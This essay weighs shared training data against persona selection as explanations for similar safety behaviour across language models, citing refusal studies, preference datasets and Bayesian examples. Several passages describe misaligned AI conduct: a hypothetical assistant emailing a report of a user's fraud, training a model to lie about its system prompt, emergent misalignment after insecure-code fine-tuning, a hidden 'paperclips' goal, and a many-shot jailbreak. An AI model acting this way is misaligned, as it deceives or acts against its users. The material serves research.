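# Do shared training data and recipes, rather than persona selection, explain why language models behave alike on safety?

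## Which safety behaviours language models share, and how they are trained

Large language models learn to continue text. Developers train them further to turn them into chat assistants, and part of this training aims to teach them to decline harmful requests and to balance caution with helpfulness. Assistants from competing companies often end up behaving alike. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by form. Across the whole set, OpenAI's GPT-4o most often refused with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with "I can't assist with that request". Each of these two models refused more than three quarters of the prompts, so at least half of the prompts drew a refusal from both. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and Llama-3.1-70B gave none in 68%.

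There are two rival explanations for why language models behave alike on safety. The persona-selection view is that each model learned a similar assistant character from ordinary text, and later training only selected that character. The shared-data view is that the models are alike because developers trained them on the same examples and on text written by the same older models, using procedures copied from one another. Both are claims about particular stages of training.

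### From raw text to assistant

Pretraining adjusts a network's parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. The resulting base model can continue a recipe or a threatening letter equally well, and it does not consistently refuse any kind of request.

Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. If the examples include refusals, the model learns to refuse, often in the same words.

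The next step uses a preference dataset, which contains pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled with the answer that a human or another model preferred. HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are two widely used public examples. A developer can train a reward model on such pairs to give every answer a score r. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences likely. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

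Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of its starting point, π₀, and minimises −log σ(β[log π(A)/π₀(A) − log π(B)/π₀(B)]), where A is the preferred answer, B is the rejected one, and β sets how far the model may move from π₀. Each step raises the probability of A relative to B, compared with the starting model. DPO and methods that use a reward model can train on the same pairs of answers, so two developers can share a dataset while using different recipes. A recipe here means the post-training procedure (stages, objectives, settings and rules for raters), as distinct from the training text.

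Olmo 3's safety behaviour rose and fell with the data used at each training stage. Outsiders can study these changes because the developer released the model from every stage and all the data. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study from the MATS research programme, ran the same values test on the 7-billion-parameter version after each stage. The base model complied with harmful requests. SFT, whose data included explicit safety examples, made it more cautious. DPO then partly reversed that change, which nobody seems to have intended. The final round of reinforcement learning changed little, possibly because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

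A comparison of Llama with Gemma is mainly a comparison of pretraining data, even when the models are described as having "different architectures". Architecture is the layout of the network, meaning the number and width of its layers and the way each layer passes information between tokens. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral all use the same basic layout, the decoder-only transformer, and vary it in size and detail. This layout is easy to copy because developers publish their designs and the common software for training and running models works best with standard ones. Each developer collects, filters and mixes its own pretraining text, and most don't disclose the mixture, although the corpora must overlap a good deal because all the developers draw on the public web.

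A few models depart from the standard layout. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, for example, mixes transformer layers with Mamba layers. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested it and 18 other models on biology prompts, including 15 that they wrote so that any well-aligned model should refuse. Nemotron refused in 89% of trials. Of two transformers tested, Kimi K2.6 refused in 100% and Llama 3.3 70B in 1.3%. One hybrid model is weak evidence, but these figures suggest that layout is a poor predictor of refusal.

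### Five kinds of similarity

"Behaving alike on safety" covers at least five things, and a cause that explains one of them may not explain the next.

Most obviously, language models tend to refuse the same kinds of request. The 16 models that Li and colleagues studied refused about 95% of prompts about violent crime, but only 47% of prompts seeking specialised advice. A common ordering like this could come from shared training examples. It could equally arise because some requests are plainly worse than others, and every developer's lawyers and raters can see that.

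Copying is a more plausible explanation for the shared wording of refusals, because a model can refuse a harmful request without using the verb "assist". Wording has also changed similarly across companies. Early 2024 models from both OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4% at both. Yet the two companies' refusals differed in other ways throughout, and Qwen3-32B apologised in 61% of its refusals, while the smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 14%.

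Assistants also rank values, putting one legitimate aim ahead of another when the two conflict. If a user asks for a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, promising the board that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, one assistant may write it while another insists on the caveats. That example comes from a test in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). In the same test, two models from different companies, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, both put unusual weight on "emotional depth".

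Untrained behaviour is behaviour that a model shows without any example of it in the post-training data. The standard case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. If models from several families generalise in the same direction, the examples alone cannot explain it, because they do not contain those answers.

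Finally, models may resemble each other internally. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* examined the internal activations of a Llama model and an Olmo model on answers expressing different values, and looked for the directions along which the values varied most. In both models, one direction ran from safe to unsafe values and another from emotion to logic. This suggests a shared internal structure, but both models were given the same example answers, written by Claude 4 Opus, so part of that structure may come from the texts rather than the models.

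### How alike, and compared with what

The largest measurement of how alike models are uses open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) extracted about 26,000 questions with many good answers from a log of real chatbot conversations. They picked 100 of these and sampled 50 answers to each from every model, using settings that encourage variety. The main results cover 25 models. To compare two answers, they turned each into a vector with an OpenAI embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and computed the similarity of the vectors.

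The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. It was 82% for DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's qwen-max, and 81% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. This is close to the similarity among a single model's answers. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same question had an average similarity above 80%. When the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two visible clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a small one in which time is a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues name shared data pipelines and contamination by AI-written text as possible causes, but say that secrecy about training leaves the exact causes unclear.

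The study shows that competing models can converge on the same phrases even when very many good answers are possible, so convergence on a refusal formula does not require a mechanism specific to safety. But the study did not measure safety behaviour. Its questions came from a pool that already excluded toxic conversations, and asking for a metaphor about time does not test refusals or conflicts between values.

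A similarity of 0.8 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Randomly paired answers from the whole pool had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of these pairs answer different questions. Jiang and colleagues warn that this range only shows the scale and is not a matched baseline. A fairer test would compare the models with different people answering the same question, or with base models.

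Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, a preprint by an independent researcher, compares training stages, but measures how often a single model repeats itself. Liu drew ten answers to each question and counted the questions on which all ten had similar enough meanings to fall into one cluster. In a chain of models built on Mistral-7B, the share of such questions was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Another chain, Tülu 3, built on Llama-3.1-8B with a different recipe, ended at only 0.5%, while the chat version of Qwen3-14B reached 28.5%, against 1.0% for its base model. Post-training therefore narrows what a model says, by an amount that depends heavily on model family and recipe. The measured share also depends on the clustering method. On a larger set of questions, one method put it at 40% and another at 79%. Even if two models each keep repeating one answer, they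 may not give the same answer as each other.

For refusals, the first thing to subtract is agreement by chance. Suppose two models each refuse 90% of a set of harmful prompts, and choose which ones independently. They will both refuse 81% of the prompts and both answer 1%, and so agree on 82% while having nothing in common except a high rate of refusal. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, built a measure for this problem. They were interested in people whom every automated system rejects, such as a job applicant who fails the screening software of every employer. Their measure divides the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed people independently:

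H = P(all systems fail the same person) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

where pᵢ is the failure rate of system i. A value of 1 means no more joint failure than chance would give.

The measure also applies to refusals, but it has little room to rise when both models refuse most prompts. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o refused 78.5% of prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 91.5%, so they would both refuse 72% by chance. Even if Llama refused every prompt that GPT-4o refused, the ratio would be only 1.09. The measure works better for failures to refuse, which are rarer. Both models would fail to refuse 1.8% of prompts by chance, and the ratio could reach 4.7. A high ratio would still not show that the models share training data, because models that have nothing in common will both refuse an obviously vile prompt. Agreement above chance can count as evidence about training only if the comparison holds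 the severity of the prompts fixed.

Bommasani and colleagues used their measure to test the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people. On three datasets from research on algorithmic fairness, classifiers that shared training data produced more joint failures. Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers, and the method of adapting that model made a large difference. Training only a small classifier on top of the frozen model led to more uniform outcomes than retraining the whole model. The experiments used image and text classifiers that predate chat assistants, so the results do not settle anything about refusals. The hypothesis is still relevant to the dispute because both rival explanations are versions of it. In one, the shared component is post-training data and recipes, and in the other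 it is the human text on which all the base models trained.

The other baseline is how much models differ when their training is identical except for the random seed, which sets the random numbers training starts from. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far apart the next-token predictions were across five seeds of each of several small Pythia models. The predictions first converged as the models learned how common each word is, diverged sharply once the models began to use context, and then slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. On rare words, the predictions ended further apart than they had started, even though every model improved throughout training.

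Comparing models that differ only in their random seed shows how much disagreement retraining alone produces. If two seeds of one model disagree on 5% of harmful prompts, then a 5% disagreement between Llama and Gemma cannot be attributed to differences between Meta and Google, and two families that agree as closely as two seeds do are as alike as retraining allows. Fehlauer and colleagues' work shows why this baseline is needed but does not provide one for refusals, because they studied only pretraining, in models of at most 410 million parameters. Li and colleagues provide a rough lower bound. They collected answers from 13 of their models again three months later, and on the prompts common to both rounds, the frequency of each feature of refusal shifted by 3 percentage points on average. Retraining would presumably add to this variation, which came only from asking the models again.

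### Where the likeness stops

Broken down by type of harm, the refusals in the study by Li and colleagues agree closely at one end and scatter at the other. Percentages of prompts refused, with the number of prompts in brackets:

| Model | Violent crimes (12) | Suicide and self-harm (15) | Defamation (13) | Specialised advice (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 93 | 42 | 20 |
| GPT-5.3 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 50 |
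| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 93 | 92 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 79 | 17 | 40 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92 | 100 | 83 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85 | 100 | 42 | 80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85 | 79 | 42 | 30 |

Each column has so few prompts that a single answer moves a figure by 7 to 10 points, but the spread on defamation is far larger. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B all refused 42% of the defamation prompts, though they may not have refused the same ones.

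Weidener and colleagues, at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, control for severity more tightly by using biology prompts in sets of three. Each set applies the same protein design task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or other closely regulated target. The 19 models received identical prompts, and their refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Whether a developer was American or Asian did not predict refusal in this sample, but the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models. The interval around that estimate runs from 6 to 78 after adjusting for the small number of models.

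Much of the Anthropic effect probably comes from external filtering rather than from what the models learned. Nearly all of the Claude refusals carried the same reason code, and on the 15 prompts that every model should refuse, all of the Claude refusals came back as blocked content. Weidener and colleagues attribute this to filtering by the service they used to access the models. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that a similar filter in front of Claude 4 Opus blocked a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Such filters can make two models look alike or different regardless of their training, so any test of the two explanations has to run on models without them.

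Models from the same developer can also behave differently. On the same 15 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused in every trial and its GPT-5.4 Mini in 11%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 96% and its lighter Flash Lite in 45%. GPT-5.5's refusal rate was closer to that of Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, than to that of GPT-5.4 Mini.

The broadest comparison of models' values, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 12 frontier models: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and a judge model placed all 12 models' answers on it.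 They measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the roughly 300,000 requests, and most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000.

On many values, the models grouped by developer. Claude models favoured ethical responsibility, and OpenAI's favoured efficiency and technical excellence. The models did not group this way on "business effectiveness", which some expressed 4.5 times as often as others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretraining data, alignment data and each company's written rules could all contribute, but their design cannot separate these influences. The design also makes differences more likely to appear, because the requests force a choice and the values were counted in the scenarios on which the models had already disagreed most. Claude models also wrote two thirds of the requests and the scales.

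*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reanalysed this test by looking at refusals. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the top-scoring answer is nearly always to refuse the request. The study scored each value by the share of its top answers that are refusals, then compared these scores with each model's ranking of the values. The Claude models strongly tended to rank high-refusal values high, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 strongly tended to rank them low. Much of the apparent difference in character between these models is therefore a difference in how readily they refuse.

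The study then rebuilt the test with milder requests and with scales that contained no refusals. As models changed under further training, the values tied to refusal in the old test still tended to rise and fall together in the new one. A general disposition towards caution seems to underlie both refusals and values. If two models refuse similar requests and also rank values similarly, both similarities may therefore reflect that disposition, and they should not count as independent evidence for either explanation.

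## Persona selection as an explanation of the similarity

A base model can serve as a crude assistant before any post-training. Given the start of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", it writes the Assistant's next lines. In one method from 2021, researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant ahead of the user's question, and the base model continued in the same manner. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic build a theory of post-training on this observation in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They credit the idea to several writers from 2022 onwards.

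### Training as evidence about a character

The theory starts from the idea that predicting text requires modeling the characters in it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way personas. They include real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more tightly as the set of traits, values and style that persists across documents from one speaker. People who write formally at work and casually to friends still have one persona, because persona and situation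 together predict what they will write.

On this view the Assistant is one more character, and at the end of pretraining its nature is still open. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over such possibilities, and each post-training example, a prompt with an answer, then counts as evidence. Possibilities under which the Assistant would give that answer gain weight, and those under which it would answer otherwise lose weight. The new distribution largely determines how the finished assistant behaves. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule:

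P(persona | data) ∝ P(persona) × P(data | persona)

P(persona) is the weight that a persona has after pretraining, and P(data | persona) is the probability that this persona would have given the answers in the training set. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one divides the products by their sum to make the new weights add up to 1. A second formula turns the weights into behaviour:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(persona | data, prompt) × P(answer | prompt, persona)

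The sum runs over all personas. *R²A* (2026), a paper on matching a model's persona to its task, uses nearly the same formula for behaviour and adds that the formula does not require the network to have separate parts for choosing a persona and acting it out.

The theory matters for how developers word refusals. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) secret. The developer could train it to answer "I do not have a system prompt" or to say that it cannot disclose the contents. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the lie would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere, because a person who tells one such lie is more likely to tell others.

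Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary for general readers, states that post-training refines and fleshes out the Assistant "roughly within the space of existing personas". This core claim is more cautious than the word "selection" suggests.

### What the theory leaves open

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant persona accounts for everything an assistant does. Post-training can also teach new skills. For example, no persona in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it. They also do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character, because the weights on different personas still depend on the conversation. This is how they explain an attack that fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. On their account, the examples are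 overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

Models also sometimes stop simulating a persona. When users asked some assistants to repeat one word many times, the output eventually degenerated into text resembling pretraining data. A model can also simulate a persona poorly, as when an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because the underlying network cannot count them. Two assistants may share such mistakes without having similar personas.

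Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about how much lies outside the persona. At one end, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. At the other, the network has no goals and resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program. The second view still allows for simple additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whichever character is speaking.

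Such additions seem most likely in refusals. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user and no Assistant in the text, and it changed the subject every time. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, but a general block on such content would produce the same result. They also cite comparisons of models' internal features before and after post-training, which found that nearly all the features existed beforehand. In one comparison, fewer than 1% were new. The new features in such studies often relate to refusal, false information, or the model's supposed emotions. Marks and colleagues don't know whether these features extend the Assistant persona or are separate from it. Either way, persona selection looks like a weaker explanation of refusals than of an assistant's general character,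 and refusals are the best-documented similarity between models.

Bayes' rule also only shifts weight among personas, leaving each persona unchanged. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on harmful data can also make the model's personas poorer and harder to tell apart. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't predict how coherent a persona will be after fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues themselves find the strictest reading, that fine-tuning only shifts weight among personas, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

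Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it will remain so as post-training grows longer and more intensive. If it becomes less important, any similarity that comes from pretraining should fade, but similarity from shared post-training data should persist.

### From one model to many

The theory describes a single model. To explain why assistants from different companies behave alike, it needs three further premises, which Marks and colleagues do not defend because their question did not require them:

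1. Developers' pretraining corpora are similar, so their base models learn similar personas.
2. Different post-training datasets favour the same persona.
3. This persona brings the same further traits with it in every model.

Developers keep their pretraining mixtures secret, so outsiders cannot directly check whether the corpora are similar, but any large sample of the public web will contain the same famous characters. When Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it should not reveal its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how Claude's post-training could have rewarded it. A model from any other developer would have seen the same example. Marks and colleagues also cite some evidence from model internals, reported in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). Several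 models have a direction that separates assistant-like characters from others even before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

Less familiar characters are a harder case. The models that Fehlauer and colleagues compared, which differed only in random seed, diverged on rare words, and something similar may hold for kinds of people whom the web seldom describes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, and that the assistant takes its values from those fragments. If so, it matters how often each kind of character appears in the corpus, as well as which characters appear, and two corpora could both contain HAL 9000 and still produce different assistants. Marks and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which the assistant behaved worse after post-training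 when the pretraining text contained more descriptions of badly behaved AI, and descriptions of well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. Where recent corpora do resemble each other, it is partly because they contain conversations with the same earlier chatbots, which is a form of shared data.

The claim that different datasets favour the same persona is convincing for broad types of persona. Companies all reward polite, accurate answers, which a conscientious professional is more likely to give than a troll. Harmful training converges similarly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that fine-tuning on four unrelated subjects drew on one shared core that the model already had.

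The claim is much weaker for finer distinctions. The two ways of hiding a system prompt suggest characters that differ in honesty. Changing only the user's request can also change what an answer implies, as in inoculation prompting, where the user explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. Raters usually judge whether each answer is helpful and harmless, not what sort of person the Assistant should be. Their choices can therefore be evidence for different characters, such as an obliging one if they keep choosing the more agreeable answer or a careful one if they reward caveats. Even one developer's datasets can have opposite effects, as Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data did on caution. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models' values often group by developer also suggests that companies select somewhat different characters.

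The premise about further traits matters most, because only it covers behaviour nobody trained. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows how an assistant can acquire such traits. The researchers fine-tuned models on stories about two rival types of character, for example helpful ones and dismissive ones. Both types reacted oddly when told not to do something, but one type would mention bees and the other crows. The animal the Assistant mentioned therefore showed which type had influenced it. Characters similar to the Assistant influenced it most. When a system prompt made the Assistant sarcastic, sarcastic characters gained influence. The result also held when the researchers fine-tuned a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the same stories and prompted it to take on an assistant-like persona.

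This supports the idea that an assistant picks up habits from the characters it resembles. It also shows how arbitrary those habits can be. If two corpora described equally helpful people with different habits, the resulting assistants would be equally helpful but have different habits. For the premise to hold, the corpora must therefore contain the same types of people and also give them the same habits.

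There is some evidence that harmful traits carry over between models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic pairs of instructions and answers, based on web texts about villains, produced broad misalignment across models. Fine-tuning on the original human-written texts did not do so reliably. The format of the training data therefore seems to matter as well as the character it describes.

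### An invented example

To apply the formula with invented numbers, suppose that models A and B each have three candidate characters for the Assistant: a careful one, an obliging one and a hostile one. Model A gives them weights of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Model B gives them 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, perhaps because its pretraining text contained fewer careful people. Both models then train on examples of the Assistant politely refusing harmful requests. In both, the careful character would refuse politely with probability 0.9, the obliging one with 0.3 and the hostile one with 0.1.

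After one example in model A, the products of weight and probability are 0.27, 0.15 and 0.02. They add up to 0.44, so the careful character's new weight is 0.27/0.44, or 0.61. In model B the same calculation gives 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. If the examples are independent, five of them multiply the starting weights by 0.9⁵, 0.3⁵ and 0.1⁵, which are about 0.59, 0.0024 and 0.00001.

We can also train a fresh copy of B on ten polite refusals from another company, with different requests and wording. These distinguish the characters less sharply, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The last column of the table gives the chance that the model politely refuses another request like those in the first set.

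| Model and training | Careful | Obliging | Hostile | Polite refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before training | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| A, five examples | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.90 |
| B, before training | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B, five examples | 0.98 | 0.02 | under 0.001 | 0.89 |
| B, ten different examples | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.90 |

The starting weights have little effect on the final ones. Each of the first five examples triples the odds of the careful character against the obliging one, so together they multiply the odds by 243. Model A's starting odds were 3.6 times model B's, a gap that little more than one example would close. Each of the ten different examples only doubles the odds, but together they multiply them by 1,024. Base models can therefore differ a good deal in how common each character is and still end up with the same one, as long as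 none gives the careful character zero weight. Real examples written under one set of guidelines are far from independent, so the weights would move more slowly than they do here.

After the same five examples of refusals, models A and B refuse equally often. A supporter of persona selection would say that the same character was selected in both. A supporter of the shared-data explanation would attribute the similarity to the shared examples, and could add that a model with no characters, which had only learned to imitate refusals, would refuse just as often. The copy of B with different training data doesn't help decide between the explanations, because its ten examples were also refusals. Even close agreement on behaviour that developers trained therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

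The two models can still differ in behaviour that nobody trained. Suppose that the assistant has access to email and a user mentions having faked some expense claims. Neither training set contains anything like this, and the obliging and hostile characters would never report the user. In model A's pretraining text, careful people tend to report fraud, so its careful character would report the user with probability 0.7. In model B's text, careful people tend not to get involved, and the probability is 0.1. After training on the same five refusals, model A reports the user in about 70% of cases and model B in about 10%, although they still refuse harmful requests almost equally often.

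If both models instead gave the careful character a probability of 0.7, A would report the user in 70% of cases, B in 68%, and the copy of B with different training data in 70%. The refusals alone could not explain this agreement, because they contain nothing about expense claims. The agreement comes from the trait that each model had already associated with careful people in pretraining.

Such a test works only if the post-training data contain nothing relevant to the behaviour, which is hard to establish for a company's private dataset, and if the characters differ on that behaviour. If the obliging character would report the fraud as readily as the careful one, two models could agree without having selected the same character. Disagreement would be evidence only against the premise that the character has the same further traits in every model, and persona selection could still be a good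 description of each model separately.

### Explaining the opposite result

An online commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that most of their evidence would have fitted the theory equally well if it had come out the other way. The commenter's example was emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. If the model had stayed harmless, a supporter of persona selection could have said that the theory predicted this, because most people who write insecure code are badly taught and mean well. The commenter thought that surprising predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence.

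One of the post's authors replied that the training examples don't look like honest mistakes. A user asks for help with code, and the answer adds a security hole for no apparent reason. The author estimated that in about a sixth of the examples, the answer opens a file to every user of the machine without being asked to. If the trained model had turned out harmless, the author would not have counted that as strong evidence against the theory, but thought it would have been absurd to count it as evidence in favour. The author also cited a model that was trained on archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. A person who uses those names is plainly more likely to be from that century than from this one.

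The reader conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away but pressed the point about insecure code. Malicious programmers are so rare that, even after seeing a security hole, one should still bet on incompetence. The author answered that what matters is the change from the original model. Dividing Bayes' rule by the starting weight shows why:

P(persona | data) / P(persona) = P(data | persona) / P(data)

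A persona gains weight whenever it predicts the data better than the model's personas do on average, even if it was rare at the start. If malicious programmers are more likely than average to add such holes, training on the holes must raise the weight of malicious personas. The author has the stronger argument about the direction of the change.

The theory is less successful at predicting the size of the change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one persona in a thousand is malicious and that it is ten times as likely as any other to write each insecure example. One example raises its weight from 0.1% to 1%, and six independent examples raise it to 99.9%. Real models do not become nearly that harmful. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the original experiments produced misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and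 in 6% on a wider set of 48. Perhaps the examples are far from independent, or perhaps the malicious persona behaves well most of the time. The theory allows either explanation and does not predict which to expect, so the reader's complaint is justified here.

The author also denied looking for evidence to fit a theory, since emergent misalignment was one of the results that had persuaded the author and others to take personas seriously. The reader was not convinced, and argued that someone who had seen the opposite result might have found it persuasive too, a possibility that only a prediction recorded beforehand could rule out.

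Persona selection is even harder to test as an explanation of similarity between models, because it can account for either result. A supporter can explain agreement on something nobody trained by saying that the same persona emerged in both assistants, and disagreement by saying that the two base models had attached different traits to it. Researchers can prevent this by prompting each base model to write as a careful assistant before post-training, and recording what that character does in the situations they plan to test. *Story Imprinting* avoids part of the problem by choosing the bees and the crows and writing them into the stories, so the habit of each type of character was known before the Assistant was questioned.

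## The argument from shared datasets and recipes, premise by premise

The shared-data explanation does without characters. Applied to models from different companies, it rests on four premises:

1. The models under comparison had overlapping post-training data, or their developers followed the same recipe.
2. The data show the behaviour that the models share.
3. Data of this kind produce the behaviour whatever base model a developer starts from.
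4. Without the overlap, the models would be less alike.

The last premise is easy to overlook. Two pupils who copy from the same crib sheet may both write that water boils at 100 °C. The sheet was enough to produce that answer, but both probably knew it already. Similarly, models could learn to refuse from a shared dataset and still behave alike because of something else, which would have made them refuse without it.

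Some of the premises are better supported than others. Published reports document shared data for some open models but almost no closed ones. Anyone can check what the public datasets contain. Experiments that train several base models on the same data could test whether the base model matters. The claim that models would behave less alike without the overlap in training is mostly an assumption.

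### Two public preference datasets

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers in the United States, and some hired through Upwork, chatted with Anthropic's language models. At each turn the worker saw two answers and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. For the helpfulness half, workers asked for help with any task they liked and picked the better answer. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful and picked the more harmful answer, so training treats the answer they rejected as the preferred one.

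Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what counts as harmful. By the time it chose which workers to keep, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the human judge with GPT-4. Cui and colleagues took prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects, using written criteria. The scores give preference pairs, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as preferred. Cui and colleagues also asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the individual students 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another.

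| | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons | 63,967 prompts, 255,864 answers, 340,025 pairs |
| Source of prompts | Crowdworkers | Six public datasets |
| Source of answers | Anthropic models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | 17 models, among them GPT-4, ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 Chat |
| Judge | The crowdworker who wrote the prompt | GPT-4 |
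| Criteria | Helpfulness in one half, harmfulness in the other | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |

### Which models trained on them

Meta's Llama 2 is the clearest case of a company using a competitor's safety data. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model, lists about 2.9 million comparisons available for training its reward models. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset supplied 166,000, just under 6%. Meta's own raters supplied 1.4 million, and the rest came from other public sources, such as Stack Exchange and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. The 6% figure understates Anthropic's influence on safety, because Meta trained a separate reward model for safety, and its training data included all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and all of Meta's own safety data.

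Meta used HH-RLHF only to train Llama 2's reward models, which scored answers that Llama 2 had written. For supervised fine-tuning, Meta set aside millions of third-party examples and used 27,540 that its vendors had collected. HH-RLHF may therefore have made Llama 2 more likely to refuse, but it is unlikely to be the source of the refusals' wording.

Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, used the other dataset, UltraFeedback. *Zephyr* (2023) describes SFT on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, followed by DPO on UltraFeedback. So two of the best-documented open models of 2023 used different preference datasets. There is more overlap between Llama 2 and UltraRM, the reward model that Cui and colleagues trained. Both learned from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and a Stanford collection of human preferences. But none of these datasets is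 about safety, so sharing them does not explain why models refuse similar requests. For the argument to hold, the models must share data that bear on the behaviour being explained.

The training data of other open models is harder to trace. *TuCo* (2025), a paper on how much fine-tuning contributes to individual answers, describes the post-training data of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma as mixtures of public, private and synthetic text that include safety data. Meta and Google may have used the same public text, but their private text could differ completely.

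The research institute Ai2 publishes the post-training data for its Tülu and Olmo models, so outsiders can check it for overlap. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama, and Olmo 3 from Ai2's own base model. If the two behave alike, that is weak evidence for a persona common to all pretraining text, because Ai2 designed the post-training of both.

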